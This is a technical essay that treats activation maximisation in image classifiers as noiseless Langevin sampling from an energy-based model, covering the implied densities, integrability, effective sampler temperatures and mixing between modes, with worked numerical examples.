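# Activation maximisation as sampling from an energy-based model

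## Activation maximisation, energy-based models and Langevin sampling

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network. A researcher picks an output or internal unit, starts from a blank or random image, and changes the image in small steps to make the unit respond more strongly. The final image shows a pattern that excites the unit, and researchers treat this pattern as a clue to what the unit detects. Langevin sampling, a method from statistics and physics, draws random samples from a probability distribution and works even when only the ratios of the probabilities can be computed.

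If we treat a unit's response to an image as the logarithm of a probability density, so that a stronger response means a more probable image, then a step of activation maximisation is a step of Langevin sampling without the random part. On this view, the images researchers have been making this way since 2009 are closely related to samples from a distribution implicit in the network, and what statisticians know about sampling is relevant to interpreting them. The view rests on several assumptions, some safer than others.

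### Classifiers, logits and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image x, written as a long list of pixel values, and returns one number for each of K classes. Researchers call these raw numbers logits and write them f_1(x), …, f_K(x). A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. To turn logits into probabilities, the network applies the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

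p(class c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

The softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

To train a classifier, engineers compute how its error changes with each of the network's weights and adjust the weights accordingly. The algorithm that does this, backpropagation, can equally well hold the weights fixed and compute how an output changes with each pixel. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇f_c(x): a list as long as the image, with one entry per pixel, giving the direction in which a small change to the image raises the logit fastest. (Here ∇ always means the gradient with respect to the image, never the weights.) Activation maximisation follows that direction repeatedly:

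x' = x + η·∇f_c(x)

where η is a small positive step size. For a hidden unit, its activation takes the place of the logit.

### How activation maximisation began

Activation maximisation has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at particular positions and angles. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents activation maximisation as the artificial counterpart of this search for a cell's preferred stimulus. An alternative is to search a large collection of photographs for those that excite a unit most. But the survey notes that the collection may lack an image that would reveal what the unit responds to, and that if the top photograph shows a bird on a branch,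 one can't tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They looked for the image of fixed norm that maximises a given hidden unit's activation, meaning its total input before the nonlinearity, much as a logit is a class's value before the softmax. They used deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, with 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural scenes. Each run began from random pixels. After every gradient step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples, and they stopped when the activation no longer rose by much.

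They repeated this from nine random starting points for each unit and kept the best result. Most runs ended at roughly the same picture, which surprised the researchers, because the activation of a unit three layers up is a highly irregular function of the image and could have had many separate peaks. They also fed each unit's optimal pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the units that had produced them. On larger patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single best pattern, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked before only because the first images were so simple.

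The same report contains an early comparison between maximising and sampling. A deep belief network is a generative model, so one can draw random images from it. Erhan and his co-authors fixed one unit in the "on" state and drew images from the network using Gibbs sampling, which randomly updates variables in turn. They showed that if these images cluster tightly enough around a single picture, their average should nearly match the activation-maximising image. In the experiments, the two often did not match. The samples looked like whole digits or patches from the training data, while the maximising images looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues considered the two methods complementary, and thought the parts might well show more accurately what a single unit does.

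Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to a large supervised classifier, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection. They started from the zero image (the average training image, since they had centred the data) and maximised

f_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets how heavily large values count against the image. The results were ghostly but recognisable composites, with several views or parts of an object in one frame.

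They maximised the logit of the class rather than its softmax probability, because the probability can be raised by lowering the logits of all the other classes, without adding anything that belongs to the class of interest. (They call the logit the "class score", which is unrelated to the statistical term "score" defined below.) When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less striking. This may also have been because the gradient of a softmax probability contains that probability as a factor, so it is nearly zero wherever the classifier gives the class almost no chance, and the search can stall there.

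Plain gradient ascent on larger networks is known to produce images that people can't recognise. In an example from their survey, Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and maximised the "bell pepper" output of a standard ImageNet classifier. They obtained high-frequency static that the classifier labels a bell pepper. Much of the later work tries to fix this problem. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski et al., 2015) introduced several forms of regularisation, which are extra rules that push the search towards smoother or more natural images. Each rule makes the image easier to interpret but also makes it depend on something other than the network.

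### Energy-based models

A probability density p(x) over images assigns each possible image a non-negative number, and these numbers must integrate to one over all images. An energy-based model meets the requirement by construction:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,  with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

The function E is called the energy, a term from physics, where systems are more often found in low-energy states. Likewise, an image with low energy has high density. The constant Z, the partition function, only scales the density so that the total probability is one. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) point out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that any function that takes an image and returns a single number can serve as E. The only condition is that Z must be finite.

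Because E can be chosen so freely, the partition function Z can almost never be computed. The softmax also has a normalising constant, but it is a sum over classes, with only ten terms for handwritten digits. Z has to cover every possible image, and there would be about 10²³⁶ of them even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white. In *A Tale of Three Probabilistic Families*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2018) attribute to this difference the fact that classifiers are so much easier to train than models of the images themselves.

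Fortunately one can do a good deal without Z. The score of a density is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to x, and for an energy-based model

∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) − ∇ log Z = −∇E(x)

The last term vanishes because, with the model's weights fixed, Z is the same for every image. Song and Kingma (2021) build much of their tutorial, *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, on this equation. Z does change with the weights, so it remains an obstacle to training.

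### The Langevin update

Langevin sampling uses the score to draw samples. From the current image x it computes a new one:

x' = x + η·∇ log p(x) + √(2η)·z

where z is a fresh list of independent random numbers, one per pixel, from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Song and Kingma write the same update with a step size ε, and setting η = ε²/2 turns their version into this one.

The score term moves the image towards higher density. The noise term moves it randomly, so that it can leave a peak and visit the surrounding region. The procedure is a sampler because of the relative size of these two terms. If η = 0.01 and a pixel's score stays at 1, the score term moves the pixel by 0.01 in a single step, while the typical random move is 0.14. Over many steps, the score moves add up and the random moves partly cancel, so the two become comparable. After a hundred steps, the score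 term has moved the pixel by 1, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

For a single pixel whose true density is standard normal, we can calculate the balance between the gradient and the noise exactly. The log density is −x²/2 plus a constant, so the score is −x and the update is x' = (1 − η)x + √(2η)·z. Without the noise, x shrinks towards 0, the peak of the density, and stays there. The noise keeps x moving, and its distribution converges to one with mean 0 and variance 1/(1 − η/2). This variance is 1.005 for η = 0.01 and approaches the correct value of 1 as the steps get smaller.

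In general, under some regularity conditions on the density, the distribution of x approaches p as the step size goes to zero and the number of steps goes to infinity. Real runs use a finite step size, which introduces an error. Adding a Metropolis–Hastings test, which accepts or rejects each proposed move, removes this error. The guarantee doesn't limit how long x takes to approach p in distribution, and for images it can take very long.

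### The two updates compared

Now choose the energy to be minus the logit, E(x) = −f_c(x). The density is then proportional to exp(f_c(x)), its score is ∇f_c(x), and the two procedures read:

Activation maximisation: x' = x + η·∇f_c(x)

Langevin sampling: x' = x + η·∇f_c(x) + √(2η)·z

Activation maximisation differs from Langevin sampling only in that it adds no noise. Du and Mordatch (2019) trained neural networks as energy functions and drew images from them with Langevin steps. In a footnote to *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, they remark that the deterministic version of their sampler searches for the image of lowest energy. With E = −f_c, that is the image with the highest logit. However, they trained their networks to give real images low energy, which standard classifier training does not require of the logits.

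Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, interpreted activation maximisation as approximate Langevin sampling from an energy-based model. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, stated the correspondence for the logits of an ordinary classifier. The 2016 version multiplies the softmax probability of the class by a separate density that favours realistic images. Srinivas and Fleuret instead use the gradient of the bare logit, which the 2016 paper describes as "not quite the right term" for its sampler.

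The match is also less close for the published methods than for the two formulas above. Simonyan's penalty on large pixel values changes the density. Erhan's rescaling after each step restricts the search to images with the same norm, a restriction the Langevin update does not have.

### Five premises

We need five premises to get from the resemblance between two formulas to a conclusion about a network, because the algebra alone does not determine what the images mean. Each premise can be true even if the next one is false.

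1. A network output can serve as a log-density. This is close to a matter of definition, because an energy can be any function that returns a single number. It leaves open which output to use, and a logit, the logarithm of a softmax probability and a hidden unit's activation lead to different densities.

2. That density can be normalised. The sampler never computes Z, but Z must be finite or there is no distribution to sample from. If a logit is a simple weighted sum of the pixels and the pixels may take any real value, exp(f_c(x)) grows without limit in some direction and the integral is infinite. Restricting the pixels to a bounded range cures this particular problem.

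3. The procedure used in practice samples from the density. Erhan's and Simonyan's procedures have no noise term, so as they stand they climb to a peak. Even researchers who do add noise often set its size separately from the step size, which Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge gives a biased sampler.

4. The images produced are representative of the density. The peak of a distribution can look quite unlike the examples that random draws from it yield, and a sampler that has run for too short a time may have seen only one corner of the distribution.

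5. The density tells us about the network. A classifier's decisions depend only on the differences between its logits, yet the density depends on their absolute values. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded from this that images drawn from the density may be of limited use for explaining how the classifier tells one class from another.

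## The probability density implied by a network's outputs

A classifier with K classes has K logits, and any one of them could serve as a log-density over images. Grathwohl and colleagues use all of them at once, to define a single density over pairs of an image x and a label y:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z,  with Z = Σ_y ∫ exp(f_y(x)) dx

The energy of a pair is minus the logit that the network gives to that label, and one constant Z covers every class. Everything else follows from the rules of probability. Adding over the labels gives the density of an image whatever its label:

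p(x) = [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))] / Z

The logarithm of the sum in brackets is the log-sum-exp of the logits, LSE(x). It exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, which is about 6.9 for a thousand classes. So an image has high density under p(x) if the network gives at least one class a high logit.

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the probability of a label given the image. Z appears in both and cancels, and what remains is the softmax. The joint density therefore reproduces the classifier's answer on every image without any change to the network. Dividing p(x, y) by the probability of the label gives the density of images within one class:

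p(x | y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z_y,  with Z_y = ∫ exp(f_y(x)) dx

The score of this density is ∇f_y(x), the gradient that activation maximisation follows. The label y has probability Z_y / Z. Standard training never computes the integrals Z_y or Z, so a network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs may imply that nearly all images are cats.

The same algebra splits the logit into two parts, f_y(x) = log p(y | x) + LSE(x), and therefore

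∇f_y(x) = ∇ log p(y | x) + ∇ log p(x)

Changing an image to increase a class's logit makes the classifier more confident in that class and moves the image towards regions where the network's logits are generally high. These two effects can oppose each other.

Standard training fits p(y | x) to data but sets no target for p(x). Even the fit to p(y | x) is approximate. *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network trained on classification?*, a post from the ICLR machine-learning conference, explains that the true probability of each class given the input minimises the usual training loss. The post also reports experiments with networks trained on synthetic data, for which that probability could be calculated. The networks came close to it in a simple task, but simple changes to the task made a good approximation much harder.

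### From class densities to classifiers and back

Bridle (1990) named the softmax function in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, while working on speech recognition. He started from the density of the inputs in each class. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class given x as its density at x divided by the sum of all the class densities at x. This is a softmax whose logits are the log-densities.

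In one of Bridle's examples, the inputs of class j follow a normal distribution with mean m_j and variance 1 in every direction. The log-density is then −½‖x − m_j‖² plus a constant. We can multiply out the square:

−½‖x − m_j‖² = m_j·x − ½‖m_j‖² − ½‖x‖²

The squared-distance logit −½‖x − m_j‖² expands to m_j·x − ½‖m_j‖² − ½‖x‖². The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, and a linear layer with logits m_j·x − ½‖m_j‖² gives the same class probabilities. But activation maximisation on the squared-distance logit converges to m_j, the class mean, while on the linear logit it keeps moving x in the direction of m_j without limit.

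Bridle also trained such a network as a classifier, on a two-dimensional problem with ten classes based on measurements of the resonant frequencies of vowels. The means m_j started at the data averages, and training moved them away, which raised accuracy on new data from 68% to 78%. Because the averages give the density that best fits the data, training also made the network's density fit the vowels less well. In a companion chapter, *Probabilistic Interpretation of Feedforward Classification Network Outputs* (1990), Bridle adds that one should not expect this gain in accuracy if the classes really are Gaussian.

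Dai, Lu and Wu (2014), in *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, went in the opposite direction. They started with a deep classifier and wrote down a density for each class:

p(x | y) = exp(f_y(x))·q(x) / Z_y

The exponential factor reweights q, a reference distribution over images. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. Because all classes share q(x), it cancels in Bayes' rule and leaves the softmax with a constant, log p(y) − log Z_y, added to each logit. The network's bias terms can absorb that constant. *Exponential Tilting of Generative Models* (2020) points out that a plain energy-based model is the special case in which q is constant.

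Training a classifier involves comparing labels for a given image, while fitting these densities involves comparing images for a given label. When Dai and colleagues fitted the densities alone, using the training images of all classes as a stand-in for q, the error on handwritten digits fell from 1.03% to 0.85%, but the error of AlexNet, a standard network of the time, rose from 40.7% to 45.8% on ImageNet. Fitting the densities first and then training normally gave the lowest error on both datasets (0.78% and 39.6%).

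Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016) showed in *A Theory of Generative ConvNet* that a classifier determines a density for each class if one class consists of images drawn from q and has its logit fixed at zero. The odds of any other class c against this base class are exp(f_c(x)) times a constant. By Bayes' rule, the same odds equal p(x | c) / q(x) times a constant, so p(x | c) is proportional to exp(f_c(x))·q(x).

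The classifiers that researchers usually visualise don't meet this condition. None of ImageNet's thousand categories is white noise, for example, so a researcher who visualises an ImageNet classifier has to add q separately. Researchers can also include the base class deliberately. Wu and colleagues describe a method, due to Tu, that repeatedly trains a classifier to tell real examples from samples of the current model, then multiplies the model's density by the exponential of the classifier's logit.

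Grathwohl and colleagues' version has no reference distribution and uses a single constant Z, while Xie and colleagues' version has a separate unknown constant for each class. With separate constants, the logits alone don't determine p(y | x) or p(x), and a classifier requires extra learned parameters. Grathwohl and colleagues think this difference explains why their model, which they trained partly as a density, worked so well. The two formulas describe the same density if the bias terms have already absorbed the class constants and the reference distribution q is flat.

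### Logit, probability or log-probability

Researchers have maximised three quantities for a class c: the logit f_c, the softmax probability s_c = p(c | x), and its logarithm, log s_c. Nguyen and colleagues compare the gradients of all three in a supplement to *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. The table below gives each gradient and the density that results from treating the objective as a log-density.

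| Objective | Gradient with respect to the image | Implied density, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Logit f_c | ∇f_c | exp(f_c) |
| Probability s_c | s_c·(∇f_c − Σ_j s_j·∇f_j) | exp(s_c) |
| Log-probability log s_c | ∇f_c − Σ_j s_j·∇f_j | s_c |

The second gradient is the third multiplied by s_c, which can stall a search. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this factor is why maximising the plain probability had produced poor images. Simonyan said the images were poor because the search could raise the probability by lowering the other classes' logits.

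The log-probability helps to separate these explanations, because its gradient contains the other classes' logits but lacks the factor s_c. Nguyen and colleagues found that it worked well and recommended it for future work. This supports their explanation only moderately, because they used the log-probability with learned priors that keep the images realistic. Without such priors, Simonyan's worry may still apply.

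Unlike the logit, which has no upper bound, the log-probability cannot exceed zero, and its gradient approaches zero as s_c approaches 1. Under the density it implies, all images that the classifier assigns to the class with near certainty are about equally probable, whether they are good photographs or static. The plain probability implies an even flatter density. Since s_c lies between 0 and 1, exp(s_c) lies between 1 and e, so no image can have more than about 2.7 times the density of any other. A sampler that used this density would move almost at random.

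Whether the logit is a legitimate choice depends on where p(x) comes from. Nguyen and colleagues take p(x) from a separate model of images, so the right term to add is the log-probability, log p(c | x). They interpret a search with no image model as one in which p(x) is uniform. In the joint density of Grathwohl and colleagues, p(x) comes from the classifier itself, through the log-sum-exp of its logits. The gradients of log p(x) and log p(c | x) then sum to exactly the gradient of the logit for class c. Following the logit and also adding a separate image model therefore puts two priors in the density, the classifier's and the image model's.

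### An example with three classes

Suppose a network with three classes gives image A the logits (4, 2, 1) and image B the logits (9, 8.5, 8), and we want an image of class 1.

| Quantity used as log-density | Image A | Image B | Comparison of densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 4 | 9 | B is 148 times denser |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.84 | 0.51 | A is 1.4 times denser |
| Log-probability of class 1 | −0.17 | −0.68 | A is 1.7 times denser |
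| Log-sum-exp of all logits | 4.17 | 9.68 | B is 247 times denser |

The class 1 logit gives B a density about 148 times that of A, since exp(9 − 4) ≈ 148. But the classifier assigns class 1 a much higher probability for A than for B. B produces high logits for all three classes, and the classifier gives them nearly equal probabilities.

The last row explains the disagreement. Under p(x), which ignores the label, B has 247 times the density of A. The classifier is less confident in B, which multiplies this ratio by 0.51/0.84, or about 0.6, giving 148. All of B's advantage comes from the overall size of its logits, which standard training does not constrain.

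The gradients differ in the same way. At image A, the gradient of the log-probability is roughly 0.16·∇f_1 − 0.11·∇f_2 − 0.04·∇f_3. Following it raises the first logit relative to the other two, and a change that raises all three equally does not affect the log-probability. The gradient of the logit, ∇f_1, does not depend on the other classes' logits, so following it could lead from an image like A to one like B.

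### When the total mass is infinite

Each of these densities exists only if its integral over all images is finite. Most image classifiers alternate linear layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. A network built only from these parts is piecewise linear. It divides the space of images into finitely many regions, and within each region the logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixels.

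If pixels may take any real value, some regions extend to infinity, and the integral of exp(f_c(x)) is finite only if the logit eventually falls along every direction. If the logit rises or stays level along even one direction, the density doesn't die away inside a tube around it, and because the tube has infinite volume, the integral diverges. With a single pixel, the logit −|x|, which two ReLUs can produce, gives a total mass of 2, while the logit max(0, x) gives an infinite mass. Standard training does nothing to ensure that the logit falls along every direction in the space of photographs, which has hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

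Xie and colleagues state that their density would not be integrable without its reference distribution. This is certain for the model they analyse in most detail, because the function in the exponent is a sum of ReLU outputs. The sum can't be negative, so its exponential is at least 1 everywhere. An ordinary classifier's logit can be negative, so whether its exponential is integrable depends on the network's weights.

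With the log-probability as the objective, at least one class must have infinite mass. The class probabilities of any image add up to 1, so the classes' masses add up to the integral of 1 over the whole space, which is infinite. Other classes can have finite mass: with one pixel x and logits 0 and −|x|, the second class has a mass of about 1.39, while the first has infinite mass. The density exp(s_c) has infinite mass for every class, since it never falls below 1.

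One remedy is to limit the range of the pixels, as image files already do, usually with values from 0 to 255. On a bounded range, a continuous logit has a largest value M, and the integral can't exceed exp(M) times the volume of the range. The sampler then has to keep pixels within this range, because a Langevin step can move them outside it. Grathwohl and colleagues scale their training images to the range from −1 to 1, but they define their density over all real inputs, and their update includes no step to keep pixels in range.

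The other remedy is a Gaussian reference distribution. If q is white noise, with each pixel independently normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the log-density becomes

f_c(x) − ‖x‖²/(2σ²) + constant

A piecewise linear logit grows at most linearly with the norm of the image, while the penalty grows with the square of the norm, so the integral is finite. The logit minus this penalty is Simonyan's objective with λ = 1/(2σ²). When σ is 1, the penalty is the −½‖x‖² term that cancelled in the softmax in Bridle's example. If we use the log-probability instead of the logit, any proper reference distribution gives a finite integral, because s_c·q can't exceed q.

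Xie and colleagues showed that, with a Gaussian reference, the density defined by a ReLU network is piecewise Gaussian. In a region where the logit is α + B·x, completing the square gives a piece of a normal distribution with mean σ²B and standard deviation σ. B is the gradient of the logit, which backpropagation computes. The score is (σ²B − x)/σ², so each Langevin step pulls the image towards σ²B, which is determined by which ReLUs are active. A peak inside a region must satisfy x = σ²·∇f_c(x). Activation maximisation with Simonyan's penalty, if it converges inside a region, therefore ends at an image that is a scaled copy of the logit's gradient at that image.

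The two remedies can lead to very different images for the same logit. For a linear logit w·x with pixels limited to the range from −1 to 1, the image with the highest density has every pixel at −1 or 1, matching the sign of its weight. With the Gaussian reference, the image with the highest density is σ²w, so each pixel is proportional to its weight.

Wu and colleagues list white noise and a uniform distribution on a bounded range as possible choices for the reference q. They also explain that if the exponent is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the weights are fitted to data by maximum likelihood, the resulting density is the closest to q of all those that reproduce the data's average feature values. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. So q determines whatever those averages leave unspecified.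 Xie and colleagues chose white noise because it is the least structured distribution with a given variance, but it looks nothing like a photograph. Unlike the weights in Wu and colleagues' result, a classifier's logits don't come from fitting a density to data.

### Hidden units

The construction carries over to a hidden unit with activation a(x):

p(x) = exp(a(x)/T)·q(x) / Z

The temperature T, a positive number, controls how strongly the density is concentrated on images that excite the unit. If one image raises the activation by 5 more than another, and q is equal for both, its density is 148 times higher at T = 1, about 2.7 times higher at T = 5 and 22,000 times higher at T = 0.5. For a logit, T = 1 is the value at which Bayes' rule gives the classifier's own probabilities. A hidden unit has no softmax attached, so the researcher has to choose T, and the scale of its activation is partly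 arbitrary.

The density also depends on whether a(x) is the value before or after the ReLU. After the ReLU, a(x) is never negative, so without a reference distribution the mass is always infinite. Where the unit is off, the density is proportional to q and the unit's gradient is zero, so the unit doesn't affect the direction of a search that starts there. The value before the ReLU, which Erhan and his colleagues maximised, usually has a nonzero gradient there.

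Dai and colleagues tried the construction on AlexNet. To study the second convolutional layer, which has 256 filters, they removed the layers above it and chose an image size at which each filter outputs one number. They treated these 256 numbers as the logits of 256 classes. With a white-noise reference of σ = 10, they drew images for individual filters using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a relative of Langevin sampling that gives the image a random momentum and follows its motion for many steps. They did the same for the output classes, and judged the images meaningful and varied.

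## How noise turns gradient ascent into sampling

In a Langevin update the step size η determines the noise, which must have standard deviation √(2η). Researchers who add noise to activation maximisation often set the two separately, so their update is

x' = x + η·∇f(x) + s·z

Here f is the quantity to maximise (a logit, a log-probability or a hidden unit's activation), and s is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. With small steps this update still samples from a density, though usually not from exp(f(x)).

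### The effective temperature

We can find the density by comparing this update with a correct Langevin update for exp(f(x)/T), which has a step size h of its own:

x' = x + (h/T)·∇f(x) + √(2h)·z

The gradient terms agree if h/T = η, and the noise terms agree if 2h = s². Together these give

T = s²/(2η)

The sampler's effective temperature is T = σ²/(2η), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and η is the step size. With small steps, the sampler draws images from the original density raised to the power 1/T. For η = 0.01, σ = 0.14 gives a T of about 1. Reducing σ tenfold to 0.014 lowers T a hundredfold to about 0.01, because T depends on the square of σ.

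We can check the formula exactly using the earlier example of a single pixel with f(x) = −x²/2. With noise of size s, the variance of x settles at T/(1 − η/2). The density raised to the power 1/T is normal with variance T, so the formula is right for small η. The error is the factor 1/(1 − η/2), which depends only on η, so reducing the noise lowers the temperature without making the sampler more accurate.

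Gradient ascent is the case where s = 0 and therefore T = 0. As T falls, the density concentrates on its highest peak, and in the limit the single best image has all the probability. Gradient ascent doesn't generally find that image, because it climbs whichever peak it starts on. Its update is the zero-temperature limit of the Langevin update, but its results match the zero-temperature density only if there is one peak.

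### The accept–reject step

The error from finite steps remains even when T = 1, unless we add the Metropolis–Hastings test. The resulting sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), for which Nguyen and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Roberts and Tweedie, treats each Langevin step as a proposal:

1. From the current image x, propose x' = x + η·∇ log p(x) + √(2η)·z.
2. Compute α = p(x')·q(x | x') / [p(x)·q(x' | x)], where q(b | a) is the normal density of proposing b from a, with mean a + η·∇ log p(a) and variance 2η in each pixel.
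3. Move to x' with probability α, or with certainty if α is 1 or more. Otherwise stay at x and count it as a sample again.

The partition function appears in both p(x') and p(x) and cancels, so MALA needs only the energy. The two q terms correct for the gradient making some moves more likely than their reverse.

For a single standard normal pixel, the ratio simplifies to α = exp(η(x² − x'²)/4). The sampler always accepts a move towards zero and sometimes rejects a move away from it, which cancels the excess variance of the unadjusted update. With η = 0.5, it accepts a move from 1 to 3 with probability 0.37. With η = 0.01, it accepts the same move with probability 0.98, so the test has little effect.

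The test is much harder to pass for a whole image. Suppose an image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, and all 150,528 values are independent and standard normal. At η = 0.01, MALA accepts about 89% of its proposals. At η = 0.1 it accepts fewer than one in 10,000, so the image hardly ever changes. The unadjusted update with η = 0.1 gives each value a variance of 1.05 instead of 1, an error too small to notice in a picture. This is a good practical reason to drop the test, even though the distribution over whole images is then wrong.

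Dropping the Metropolis correction can make the chain diverge. If the log-density of a pixel is −x⁴, for example, the score is −4x³. With η = 0.01, a pixel more than about 7 from zero overshoots and lands even further out on the other side, and this repeats with growing steps. This can't happen with a ReLU network and a Gaussian reference distribution as long as η is below 2σ², because the gradient of the network's logit is bounded.

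Nguyen and colleagues' sampler, MALA-approx, accepts every proposal and sets the noise separately from the step size. They acknowledge in their supplement that tuning the two separately amounts to changing the temperature. One of their reasons for doing so is that stochastic gradient descent already contains some noise. This applies to training on random batches of data, but the gradient of a fixed network with respect to an image isn't random. Their other reason is that separate settings gave a better balance between the diversity and the quality of the images in practice. They also had little choice about skipping the accept–reject step, since their learned image prior estimates the score but not the density.

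The update gives the image prior and the classifier separate multipliers, η₁ and η₂, so the prior has temperature s²/(2η₁) and the classifier has temperature s²/(2η₂). Such a sampler targets the product of the two densities, each raised to a different power.

### The temperatures of published samplers

The formula can be applied to published settings, with some care about how each update is written. Grathwohl and colleagues state a general update with half the step size in front of the gradient, but they give this step size as 2, so the gradient's multiplier is 1. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, put the noise inside the step:

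x' = x + β·(∇f(x) + σ·z)

Here f includes any regularisation terms. The noise that reaches the image has standard deviation βσ, so T = (βσ)²/(2β) = βσ²/2.

| Sampler | Gradient multiplier η | Noise s | Temperature T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Langevin sampling | η | √(2η) | 1 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Du and Mordatch, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.00000125 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, separately learned prior | 1 (classifier) | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
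| Nguyen and colleagues, "noiseless" version | 1 (classifier) | 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Jiang and colleagues, without momentum | β | βσ | βσ²/2 |
| Plain gradient ascent | any | 0 | 0 |

The samplers with numerical settings in the table are all far colder than T = 1. At the temperature Grathwohl and colleagues used, raising the log-sum-exp of an image's logits by 0.001 multiplies its probability density by 485 million. With their step size, the correct noise for T = 1 would have a standard deviation of 1.41, enough to wipe out an image with pixels between −1 and 1 at every step. If they had kept the noise at 0.01 and reduced the step size to match, it would have been 0.00005, and the noise alone would have taken about 10,000 steps to spread a pixel's value by 1. They ran 20 steps per training iteration. They explain that with the correct ratio, the noise overwhelms the gradient whenever the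 steps are large enough to be useful.

Du and Mordatch also limit each entry of the gradient to 0.01, so the gradient can move a pixel by at most 0.1 per step. Limiting the entries one by one can turn the gradient into a set of directions that isn't the gradient of any function. In that case no energy corresponds exactly to the sampler, and 0.00000125 describes only the places where the limit has no effect. (The figure also assumes that the step size multiplies the full gradient, as in their algorithm; with the factor of one half in their general formula it would double.)

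Nguyen and colleagues add their smallest noise, 10⁻¹⁷, to network features rather than pixels, and it probably has no effect on most of those features. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the computer rounds the noise away unless a feature is very close to zero. When they reran an earlier, noise-free method with this noise and without its decay term, the result was qualitatively the same. The diversity of the images from their "noiseless" version must come from the starting points and the gradient steps. Another version adds noise of standard deviation 1 to the features. If this noise enters the update in full, the classifier's temperature is about 0.5, ignoring the further noise they add to the pixels and to another layer.

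In Jiang and colleagues' sampler, smaller steps lower the temperature, when they should only improve accuracy. With σ = 1, a step of 0.01 gives T = 0.005 and a step of 0.0001 gives T = 0.00005. According to the paper, step sizes typically decay towards zero, so a typical run with constant σ would gradually turn into gradient ascent. Keeping the temperature constant would require σ = √(2T/β), which grows as the step size β shrinks. Jiang and colleagues leave the step size and the noise to the user and give no values for either.

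How much a low temperature matters depends on how the network was trained. Training an energy-based model on samples from a low-temperature sampler is equivalent, apart from the learning rate, to fitting the density exp(f(x)/T) to the data. Training can adjust the scale of f to suit the sampler, so the low temperature is largely a choice of units. An ordinary classifier is trained without the sampler, and its softmax sets the scale of the logits. A sampler at T = 0.00005 then draws from a density whose logarithm is 20,000 times as steep as that of the density the logits define. Grathwohl and colleagues' network falls between these cases, because they train its softmax at T = 1 and its density, in effect, at T = 0.00005.

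### Moving between peaks

A sampler with the correct target distribution may still take a very long time to reach it. For example, a single pixel with energy E(x) = (x² − 1)² has two wells of equal depth, at −1 and 1, separated by a barrier of height 1 at 0. Each well holds half of the probability, but a sampler that starts in one crosses to the other only after a rare run of uphill noise steps.

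At low temperature, a crossing takes an average time of about 1.1·exp(1/T), counting each step of size η as a time of η. The exponential factor is 2.7 at T = 1 and 22,000 at T = 0.1. With η = 0.01 and T = 0.1, a crossing takes about 2.4 million steps on average. At T = 0.00005, the number of steps has more than 8,600 digits.

If the energy rises fast enough far from the origin and its gradient doesn't change too abruptly, Langevin sampling with very small steps is guaranteed to approach its target distribution exponentially fast, however many wells the energy has. But at low temperature the rate of approach is roughly exp(−B/T), where B is the height of the largest barrier that separates a well from a deeper one. If two kinds of image that excite a unit are separated by a barrier of 5 in its activation, the time to cross from one kind to the other contains a factor of about 148 at T = 1 and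 about 5 × 10²¹ at T = 0.1.

Lowering the temperature also makes the target more sensitive to the depths of the wells. If one of the two wells is deeper by 0.1, then at T = 0.01 it should contain about 22,000 times as many samples as the other. But runs that start evenly spread between −2 and 2 will end up in the two wells about equally often, because none can cross the barrier. The share of runs that reach a peak depends on how many starting points lead there, so it is a poor estimate of the peak's probability.

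In the example, the wells get equal shares of the chains only because equal numbers of starting points lead to them. Du and Mordatch argue that chains starting from uniform noise are equally likely to explore every mode even if they don't mix, but this doesn't hold when more starting points lead to one mode than to another. Equal shares would also misrepresent the distribution when one well is much deeper.

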